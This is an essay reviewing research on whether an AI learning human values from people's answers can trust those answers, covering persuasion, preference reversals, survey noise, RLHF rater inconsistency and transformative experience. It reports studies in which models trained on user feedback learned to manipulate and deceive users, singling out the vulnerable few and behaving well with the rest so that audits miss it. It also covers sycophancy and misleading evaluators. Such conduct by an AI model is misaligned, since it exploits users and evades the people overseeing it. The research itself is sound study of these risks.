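If asking a person about her values changes them, the machine's designer has to decide which of that person's values it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice in a model where the person's reward function is part of the situation and the machine's actions can change it.

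In their first case, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates being shown them at −100, but once they have made him a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further showing at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead, because the later gains then outweigh the first loss.

The second case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, and an assistant could give him the motivation he lacks. Once he is a poet, he will dislike it and rate each further step of that life at −10. An assistant that serves his original ambition will keep encouraging him anyway.

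In the third case, a website can show a user clickbait. She rates it highly at the time, but it leaves her disillusioned with the site and lowers her later ratings. A system that optimizes only for the next step will always choose clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The machine gains by making her easier to please, as with Bob |
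| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so influence pays even sooner |
| Those she had at the start | It can lock her into old preferences, or lead her into a life she comes to dislike, as with Derek |
| Those she would have had without the machine | It gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still reward influence |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the machine does not alter how they develop | It may permit little more than doing nothing |
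| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | It favours clickbait and makes the machine less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still lead her away from it |
| Every set she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies |

The first rule resembles how recommender systems learn from clicks. The second resembles standard RLHF, because raters judge an output after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple setting with two sets of preferences, the first rule favours changing the person whenever her long-run average rating would be higher afterwards, provided the machine plans far enough ahead. This holds however much she objects at first.

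Carroll and colleagues' comparison assumes that the machine already knows every preference the person could have and how each arises, so asking more or better questions would not settle which rule to use. The numbers would not settle it either, because the same numbers can also describe a case where the influence seems welcome. If the machine were teaching Bob to enjoy opera, which he expects to hate, many people would want it to continue. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

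### What a short conversation can change

These models show what a machine would gain from influence, but not how much a real conversation influences people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

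| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems, average of the first two studies | 13.9 points |

Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. The number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted the shift in participants' views better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when their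 partner was making things up.

This is strong evidence about what people will say at the end of a conversation, but weaker evidence about their values. The AI systems were instructed to persuade with information, so participants may have kept their values and changed their beliefs about what a policy would do. Either change is enough for a machine that needs only approval, but a machine that infers values from the approval may infer that a person cares less about travel time when she has actually accepted a false claim about deaths.

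The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The sums were small, and giving once under persuasion does not show that a person has come to value the charity more. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

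Attitudes also mostly returned to where they had been. Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But if a machine acts on the answer it gets at the end of a conversation, it acts when its influence is greatest, and the region would not reopen three maternity units when the residents' views drifted back.

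*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing answers about values. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

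| Acts discussed | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The design makes these figures hard to interpret. When people rate something twice and the first rating is extreme, the second tends to be closer to the middle even if nobody influences them, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The neutral condition mixes high and low first ratings, so this drift would partly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but randomly assigning the direction of the chatbot's push would have been more convincing.

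They also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because participants rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is indirect evidence, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade and still find it no more convincing than small talk. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed less consistently than their ratings of immorality. So even if the main result is right, a machine could reach different conclusions about whether participants' values had changed, depending on whether it asked how immoral an act was or how severely to punish it.

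It is unclear whether studying each person first would make a machine much more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

### Systems that learn from approval

The AI systems in these experiments were told to persuade. Training a system on approval can lead it to influence people even without that instruction. In experiments by Wen and his co-authors, such training similarly led models to give answers that misled evaluators about whether the answers were correct.

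In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, like the ratings people give with a thumbs-up button in a chat program. The models reliably learned to get good feedback through manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

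Because the users were simulated, this result shows what such training rewards but is little evidence of how many real people are vulnerable. It also shows why ordinary checks could miss the problem. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has only about a one in three chance of seeing at least one with a vulnerable user. The other users' answers would be honest evidence of what they value, so they would not reveal the problem.

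A milder form of influence is sycophancy, where a system affirms what its users already think. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, across different scenarios and kinds of people. Developers who choose between two models by user ratings would therefore tend to pick the more sycophantic one.

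Trust and willingness to return are judgements about the system, so they do not show that the users' values changed. But agreement can still make an answer about values unreliable. If the resident mentions that she is leaning against the merger and the machine tells her that her instinct is sound, she may stop thinking about it. When the machine later asks for her decision, she will give a firm no. If the machine does not account for its own influence, it will treat her firmness as evidence of a settled preference.

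## Preferences formed in the act of answering

Even if nobody has flattered or steered the resident, she may never have weighed travel time against deaths until someone asked her to. Her "yes" will look the same to the machine as one from someone who has held that view for years.

A preference that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question makes salient, is a *constructed preference*. An answer from someone who has no opinion is a *non-attitude*. Most of the evidence for both comes from studies that ask the same people the same question more than once or in different ways.

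### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

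Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions, but 144 students never chose the risky bet and priced the safe one higher. The students also rated their preferences as strong in the pairs they reversed as in the others, so they were not indifferent. In a later experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money after seeing each one three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. They still chose the safe bet and priced the risky one higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in 5%.

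Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downward. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the prizes affected only which bet people priced higher, and the size of the losses affected only which one they chose. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same kind of reversal among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

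Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews two decades of such findings and concludes that people often construct preferences during questioning instead of revealing ones they already had. The findings could also mean that people have a true preference and that one of the two methods distorts it, but Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if two equally legitimate methods rank the same options differently.

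Later work shows that the answers are still orderly. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, asked people to choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money, and inferred the bet's value from those choices. The reversals largely disappeared, but they came back strongly when the same people stated prices directly. Both kinds of answer were highly regular, but people seemed to use different mental processes for the two tasks. A machine that asked only for prices, or only for choices, would therefore get consistent answers and no sign that the other method would have produced a different ranking.

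### Arbitrary amounts in a sensible order

A person's answers can also be consistent with each other even when their overall level is arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a better wine above an ordinary one.

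In experiments described in the same paper, people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The first price mentioned to them affected all the prices they later named, but they consistently asked for more when the noise was longer. Later attempts to reproduce this effect, called anchoring, have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found only very weak anchoring for common goods and none for lotteries.

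If the effect does occur for less familiar questions, it matters for plans such as the merger. The resident will reliably say that less travel and fewer deaths are better, but the decision depends on how much extra travel she would accept to prevent a death. If a figure she happened to hear first determines that amount, her answers will still rise and fall in the right direction, so checking only the direction will not reveal the figure's influence.

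### People who answer without an opinion

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. His evidence in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) was a survey in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

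Converse proposed that answers changed between interviews because some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random, rather than because many people had changed their minds. If so, everyone who switched sides between the first two interviews had been guessing, and their second and third answers should be unrelated. He found almost exactly this when people were asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers to his other questions fit the model less well.

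Suppose everyone either holds a fixed view or answers by tossing a coin. If 65% of people give the same answer twice, then 30% hold a view and 70% are guessing, because half of the guessers (35% of everyone) repeat their answer by luck. More than half of the people who answered consistently would therefore be guessers.

A person who gives unstable answers may still care about something relevant to the question. Zaller, a political scientist whose model treats survey answers as samples of whatever is on a person's mind, later wrote that he had underrated opinions that citizens may be unable to express in a survey. The resident might have no stable answer about hours and deaths but still object strongly once ambulances started arriving late. The machine would need another way to learn this before it merged the units.

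### Putting a price on birds

Governments have already had to decide how far to trust people's answers about unfamiliar outcomes. After an oil spill, a court may need to put a monetary value on the loss of wildlife that nobody buys or sells. Economists developed a method called *contingent valuation*, in which they ask people how much they would pay to prevent the damage.

The best-known evidence against the method comes from Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*. They asked separate groups of people what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds with nets so that migrating birds would not drown. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by a tenth.

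Diamond and Hausman, in *Contingent Valuation* (1994), concluded that such surveys do not measure people's preferences about the outcome they describe. Someone who offers $80 may be expressing support for a good cause, or imagining a single bird covered in oil. On this view, averaging more people's answers would not help, because the answers are not noisy estimates of what the birds are worth to them. Diamond and Hausman therefore opposed using these figures to set damages or guide policy.

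Hanemann defended the method in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation* (1994). He objected that people in the bird survey were stopped in shopping malls and filled in the forms themselves. He also objected that the three cases described the deaths as much less than 1% of the bird population, less than 1%, or about 2%, so people who paid attention to the percentages could reasonably have thought the cases similar. He argued that better surveys use in-person interviews, describe a specific programme and ask people whether they would vote for it at a stated cost. Answers in well-designed surveys do vary with the size of the benefit.

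Hanemann's reply weakens the bird study as evidence that people cannot value nature, but it does less to show that careful surveys recover a figure people already had in mind. Stating a cost makes the question more like an ordinary vote, but it also gives people a number to start from, as the social security digits did. A detailed description may help people form a view, but the survey's designers then help determine what that view is. Loomes and Pogrebna raise a related problem. If preference reversals also occur for environmental goods, a government that ranks projects by what people say they would pay may favour projects that the same people would not choose in a direct comparison.

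### The same kidney cases, again and again

Designers of AI systems now face this problem when they ask people for moral judgements. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable such judgements are by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, dependent children and past violent crimes.

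Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' sides to make these pairs harder to recognise. In two of the repeated pairs, one feature favoured one patient and the other seven favoured the other patient. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 recruits who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

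On average, people departed from their own more frequent answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. This may sound low, but the scale does not run to 100%, or even to 50%. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from her own more frequent answer about 34% of the time over six presentations and 38% over ten. On the least stable pair, people were therefore more than halfway to guessing. (The average could also combine steady people with others who really were guessing.)

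People changed their answers more often on harder pairs, meaning those where their other answers implied nearly equal priority for the two patients. People who took more features into account also changed their answers more often. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise. The link with difficulty is weak support for this, because the Boltzmann-rational model also predicts more switching when two options are close in value, even if a person's values never change.

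How people weigh the features would give better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak, only 0.12 in size, and a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will vary somewhat even if the person does not. Still, the people who gave the most stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those whose answers and models were both unstable used many features throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

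Even a clear change does not show which answers to trust. Someone who uses fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what matters to her, which would make the later answers better, or she may be tired of the questions about kidneys, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues point out that her choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

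Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model on part of one person's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, predictions usually got worse as more questions separated the test data from the training data.

The study covered only days, so it shows little about how moral views develop over years. Its participants were members of the public deciding imaginary cases, and transplant doctors might answer more consistently. Most recruits did not finish three valid sessions, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

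### Ratings that train language models

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in the kind of data RLHF uses. They reanalysed two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful various requests to an AI system were.

Some people in PRISM happened to score an identical reply from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified this as a non-attitude, because a greeting is unlikely to involve anyone's values. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the reply might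 seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as apparent mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a real but unsettled preference.

These counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgement of whether a preference about the content was plausible. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that criterion. The 44 cases include only inconsistent scores, so they cannot show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

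PluriHarms compared ratings of requests that its researchers thought differed only in wording. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown. However, the study covers only three such pairs, and one researcher judged them equivalent. A rater could reasonably think that a plan to maximise power sounds less like sabotage.

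### What the 18.6% measures

Ghafouri and colleagues' main result is that, for 18.6% of requests, removing the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. To measure inconsistency, they grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each rater's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of her own ratings. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings within a theme were as scattered as her ratings in general. A rater could therefore count as inconsistent without contradicting herself about the same request.

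This measure can count good judgement as inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains both a request for safety advice and a request for help with an attack. Someone who rates the first at 10 and the second at 95 will look less consistent than someone who rates both at 95. Dividing by a rater's general variation corrects for how much of the scale she normally uses, but not for real differences between the requests. This could also help explain why the raters with lower ratios judged content 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that gap as a sign that unstable answers tend to be more permissive. It may partly arise because people who rate nearly everything in a theme as dangerous give ratings that vary little within it.

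To measure the effect on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. An appendix reports counts that differ from the headline figure. Compared with samples from all the raters, 17 verdicts changed when the samples came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Samples from randomly chosen halves would show how many changes to expect if the halves were equally consistent.

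The result is good evidence that the majority answer among five raters depends on who is in the sample, but much weaker evidence that the excluded answers reflected no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting such raters would produce better-trained models.

### What more answers can and cannot correct

Averaging more answers reduces random error but does not remove a constant bias, which the wording of a question can produce.

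Two of the equivalent pairs in PluriHarms illustrate the difference. About 90 people rated both requests in each pair.

| Pair of requests | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Manipulating a reactor | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on both pairs. Their differences cancelled out on the app requests, so either wording would have given a developer nearly the same average. The two averages for the reactor requests remained 15 points apart, and adding more raters would not have eliminated that difference.

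A developer could use both wordings and average the results, which gives about 72 for the reactor. This would make sense if people had a stable view and the two wordings distorted it equally in opposite directions. But if people formed their views from the wording, 72 reflects only the decision to use these two wordings in equal numbers. Adding a third wording would change the average, and there would be no true value for it to approach.

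This problem is more fundamental than an unknown bias. In the earlier example of a person who favours whichever option comes second, swapping the options cancels the bias because she has an underlying preference. In the formal model that Ghafouri and colleagues use, her preference can be for either option or absent. A machine with the usual error model cannot represent an absent preference, so it will interpret an even split of answers as indifference.

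### Weak preferences that are still real

Economists have a good reply to much of this evidence, which is that people's answers may vary because their preferences are weak rather than absent. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee in which people could accept or refuse a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. At prizes in between, he accepted some of the time, and more often as the prize grew. Someone who saw only his answers at one of those middle prizes might have concluded that he had no preference.

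Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right interpretation. They say it can be defensible to train a model on a mild preference, such as when a person picks one reply over another in 75% of contexts. But they object that a noise model fitted to the same record of choices would give the same result for someone whose answer depended on which reply came first.

The dispute is therefore partly about what makes answers vary. Suppose the resident can think of six reasons for the merger and four against it, and answers according to whichever one comes to mind. If each is equally likely to come to mind, she will say yes 60% of the time, and the machine could treat this as a fair summary of a divided mind. If the question mentions the deaths, reasons in favour may come to mind 90% of the time. Calling the 60% her preference and the 90% a distortion assumes that each reason deserves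 the same chance of occurring to her. Armstrong and Mindermann found normative assumptions of this kind unavoidable, but she might reject this one if she thought that one of her reasons outweighed all the others.

### Telling the cases apart

A single answer can't show whether a person had a view before the question, but several answers given under different conditions can, at least in part. Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking again later, changing the wording or order, and comparing answers to different questions about the same value. They also treat a preference's ability to predict what a person does as a sign that it is genuine.

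| Person answering | Same question later | New wording or order | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a settled view | Same answer | Same answer | Matches her answer |
| Has a weak but real preference | Varies, but leans one way | Leans the same way | Matches the leaning on average |
| Forms a view from the question | Often the same answer | Changes in a regular direction | Matches only if the real situation highlights the same things |
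| Has no view | Close to chance | Close to chance, or follows position | No connection |
| Understands the question differently | Same answer | Usually the same answer | Matches what she thought the question meant |

Asking again is the simplest test, but it takes many repetitions to distinguish a weak preference from a guess. Two independent answers from someone who favours an option 75% of the time will match 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a guesser. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 30 independent answers from one person. In the example based on Converse's survey, where 70% of people are guessing, about one in eight of those who gave the same answer five times in a row would still be guessing.

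Developers can learn about a rater more cheaply by spreading the repetitions over many questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, and at least 15 to 20, with 20 or more other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. It would identify people who answer almost at random, but not people whose answers depend on the wording, because they may give the same answer when they see the same wording again.

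Rewording is the better test for constructed preferences, provided that the two versions ask the same thing. It will not reveal that someone understands a term differently from the researchers. Someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will pass every consistency test, and a machine that interprets it as "informative" will draw the wrong conclusion from all her answers. Researchers would have to ask her what she means by the word.

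Another check, based on the gamble and bird examples, is to change the stakes. A weak preference should grow stronger as the option improves, so the resident should approve the merger more often if it would prevent ten deaths a year rather than two. If her answers hardly change, she is probably responding to something other than the size of the benefit. If they do change, she cares about deaths, but how much extra travel she would accept to prevent each death may still depend on the first figure she heard.

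Behaviour is the hardest test to pass by accident, because a survey's wording usually doesn't affect what people do months later. The test works well for questions about films or groceries, since people soon make those choices for real. The resident makes no comparable choices about mergers. The machine could observe how far she now drives to avoid a crowded clinic, but it would have to assume that she gives an hour's drive the same weight on an ordinary morning as she would during labour.

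## Judging futures without precedent

The resident has at least waited in clinics and driven to them, but nobody has lived for a thousand years or in a society of digital minds. Digital minds, if they are possible, would be people whose thoughts run on computers and who could pause or copy themselves. A machine that could bring about either future would have a strong reason to ask people first, because both would be hard to undo. But it could not check their answers against behaviour, because nobody has yet faced anything similar.

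Suppose the machine has designed a treatment that stops ageing. It asks the resident whether everyone should have it, and she says no. She may be predicting that people would be bored by the age of 300, but she knows no more about that than the machine does. She may only be reacting to the words "a thousand years". Or she may be applying a value she already holds, such as that older people should make way for younger ones, which she can do without knowing what a very long life is like. The machine would learn much about the true objective only from an answer based on such a value.

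People may not know how to apply even a firmly held value in a new world. Suppose someone has always believed that every adult should have one vote. If adults could copy themselves overnight, that could mean one vote per copy or one per original, and she has never had a reason to choose between them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) calls this kind of difficulty the *extended frame problem*. One of the paper's examples is consent. If an AI system can build a close relationship with its users, their explicit agreement may no longer show that they decided freely. Asking more people the old question would not settle what consent should mean in the new situation.

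### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul has a more general argument against relying on such answers. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, defines a *transformative experience* as one that teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and also changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child, and her imaginary one is becoming a vampire. Her argument is roughly as follows.

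1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome and weighs it by its probability.
2. If she cares what her future life would be like, its value to her depends partly on that.
3. Before a transformative experience she cannot know what it would be like, so she cannot assign the value.
4. The experience may also change the preferences by which she judges it, so she does not know which preferences to use.

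Paul suggests that people decide whether to have such experiences by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. If the resident answered on that basis, the machine would learn how curious she is, but not whether a thousand-year life is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, critics object that curiosity is a poor reason to have a child because it leaves out the child's interests. The objection is stronger when the choice would change everyone's life.

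The argument applies only where the value of an outcome depends on what it would be like to experience. The resident can oppose a society that lets companies delete the digital minds they employ, even if the resident doesn't know what it is like to be a digital mind. The machine would therefore learn more by asking about particular features of a future than by asking the resident to judge the whole future.

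### Testimony, and who could give it

Some philosophers reply that new experiences are rarely entirely new. Harman, for example, argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person some idea of parenthood. Paul answers that someone with enough experience of that kind may already have gone through the transformation. A 90-year-old resident may know what it is like to outlive most of her friends, but she can infer little from that about being 700.

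Another reply, from Horowitz, Sliwa and Dougherty (2015) in *Expecting the Unexpected*, is that people can estimate how good an epistemically transformative experience would be without knowing what it is like. In their example, it seems rational to look into a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, even though nobody can describe what they saw.

Paul objects that a person who relies on other people's ratings is not choosing authentically, because the values must be her own. This may matter a great deal to her, but a machine can still use testimony to estimate how she would fare. Suppose that 90% of the people who resemble her are glad they had a treatment, and that her own guess about whether she would be glad is right 60% of the time. If she guesses that she would not be glad, the machine's probability that she would be falls only from 90% to about 86%. Her answer therefore changes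 the machine's estimate less when the testimony is good.

Testimony also has to come from the right people. The Stanford entry describes an argument by Moss, who imagines that half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief do. Someone who does not know whether she will decline pain relief cannot rely on the figure of one half.

Pettigrew deals with changing preferences by treating a person's present and future selves somewhat like a group that has to reach a decision. He would forecast her later preferences from what happened to other people, then take a weighted average of the values that her different selves assign. Suppose the resident rates a thousand-year life at −10 now and would rate it at +5 after living 200 years. If her later self has weight *w*, the average is

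−10(1 − w) + 5w,

which is positive only if w is above two thirds. Paul objects that this treats her future self as a third party, and that it assumes the two selves' ratings are on the same scale. Pettigrew proposes a way of matching the scales, but the choice of w is still a judgement about whose preferences matter.

When no one has yet lived a certain kind of life, there is no testimony about it to average. If a treatment let people live to 700, the first report on being that age would come more than six centuries after the first treatment. The first volunteers would also be unusual, because most of them would want a very long life. And a single digital mind living among ordinary people could say little about a society of digital minds.

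Later reports may reflect desires altered by the change itself, as with Paul's vampires, who all recommend becoming one. Developers could design digital minds to enjoy whatever lives they had, so the minds' satisfaction would be evidence about the design as much as about the lives. A similar problem can arise without any design, as in the Stanford entry's discussion of parents who must decide whether a deaf child should have a cochlear implant. Adults who grew up with the implant and adults who grew up without it may both be glad of the lives they had, so their gladness doesn't show which choice was better.

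A machine could get some testimony by going in stages. Ullmann-Margalit suggests making large decisions less abrupt and easier to reverse, as couples do when they live together before marrying. The machine could offer people a treatment that adds twenty years to their lives, let them live with it and then ask again. But the earlier stages would change people's preferences, so those asked later might approve a future that the original population would have refused.

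### What a person would conclude with full information

If present answers are such weak evidence, it matters what they are meant to be evidence of. According to *ideal-adviser theories*, the right answer is what a fully informed version of the person, reasoning without mistakes, would want for her. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, it is what the informed self would want the actual person to want. The informed self would not need a map, for example, but would want the actual person to carry one.

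In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building an AI system around a collective version of this idea, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, and would act where those wishes agreed.

This approach explains how someone can be wrong about her own good. A patient who agrees to a drug because nobody told her about its fatal side effect is mistaken by her own standards, since she would refuse if she knew. It also means that a true objective can exist before anyone has formed an opinion. The off-switch game then applies as before, with U as the value she would assign to the action if she were informed.

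The value of information depends on how often her present answers match her informed ones. In the running example, obeying her is better than acting at once only if they match more than 70% of the time. For a question about thousand-year lives, nobody knows how often they match, because nobody has seen the informed answers. The machine could give her a month with the evidence and see how often she changes her mind. Frequent changes would show that her first answers are weak evidence of her informed ones, but an unchanged answer could still be wrong. If the machine could predict her informed conclusion better than she could, the theory would support consulting her but not obeying her.

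Transformative experience makes it hard to say what an informed adviser would be like. The adviser may need to have lived a thousand years to know what such a life is like, and may then no longer be able to appreciate a life of eighty years. A defender can reply that an idealised adviser would remember each life accurately and without bias. But the adviser would still need preferences to compare the two lives, and each life would have produced different ones.

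### Reflection with several defensible conclusions

Careful reflection may lead to different conclusions even when it contains no mistakes. Suppose the resident begins by thinking about a digital mind in pain. She decides that experience matters whatever produces it, and later approves of a society of happy digital minds. If she had begun with a family whose members no longer meet in person, she might have decided that a life shared by people with bodies is what matters. She would then have seen the same society as a poor substitute. She considers the same facts and accepts every step either way, but the case she considers first gives her the principle she uses to interpret the others.

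An ideal-adviser theorist can reply that she has not finished deliberating, because a perfect adviser would consider the cases in every order. She would then need a way to choose between the conclusions, such as a preference about how to settle conflicts between her preferences. Spizzirri argues that these *meta-preferences* are values too and conflict in the same way, so the process either stops at an arbitrary point or never stops. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that rational procedures construct moral truths. Spizzirri similarly replies that rival accounts of the procedure give different results, so someone still has to choose between them.

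These arguments show that agreement isn't guaranteed, but not that it is rare. People with different meta-preferences may still reach the same verdict on a particular future.

If several conclusions are defensible, the value of information must be calculated separately for each. Good's theorem still holds when any one conclusion is used as the standard, but no answer can determine which conclusion that should be. Suppose a digital society is worth +10 by the conclusion that approves of it and −10 by the one that rejects it, and that 60% of the possible orders of reflection lead to approval. The machine could take the weighted average, which is +2, but the 60% depends on how someone decides to count the orders.

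Asking would still be useful if it revealed points common to all the conclusions, such as opposition to letting companies delete their digital workers. A cautious machine could limit itself to those points. But its first question might steer her reflection, as the valet's choice of emphasis steered the billionaire's.

### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options *on a par*. In her view, the hardest choices are hard because the options are on a par, not because people lack information or the options cannot be compared.

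One argument for parity uses a small improvement. Suppose the resident judges that neither an ordinary life nor a thousand-year life is better than the other. If they were exactly equal, adding one pleasant weekend to either would make it better than the other, but she may reasonably think it would not. The lives still seem comparable, since a thousand years of misery would clearly be worse than an ordinary life.

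Uncertainty could produce the same judgement. If she thought one life was better by 50 units but did not know which, a weekend worth 0.1 would not show her which was better either. The small improvement cannot establish parity unless she already has all the relevant information. She does not have it for thousand-year lives, so it would be very hard for a machine to determine whether they are on a par with ordinary ones.

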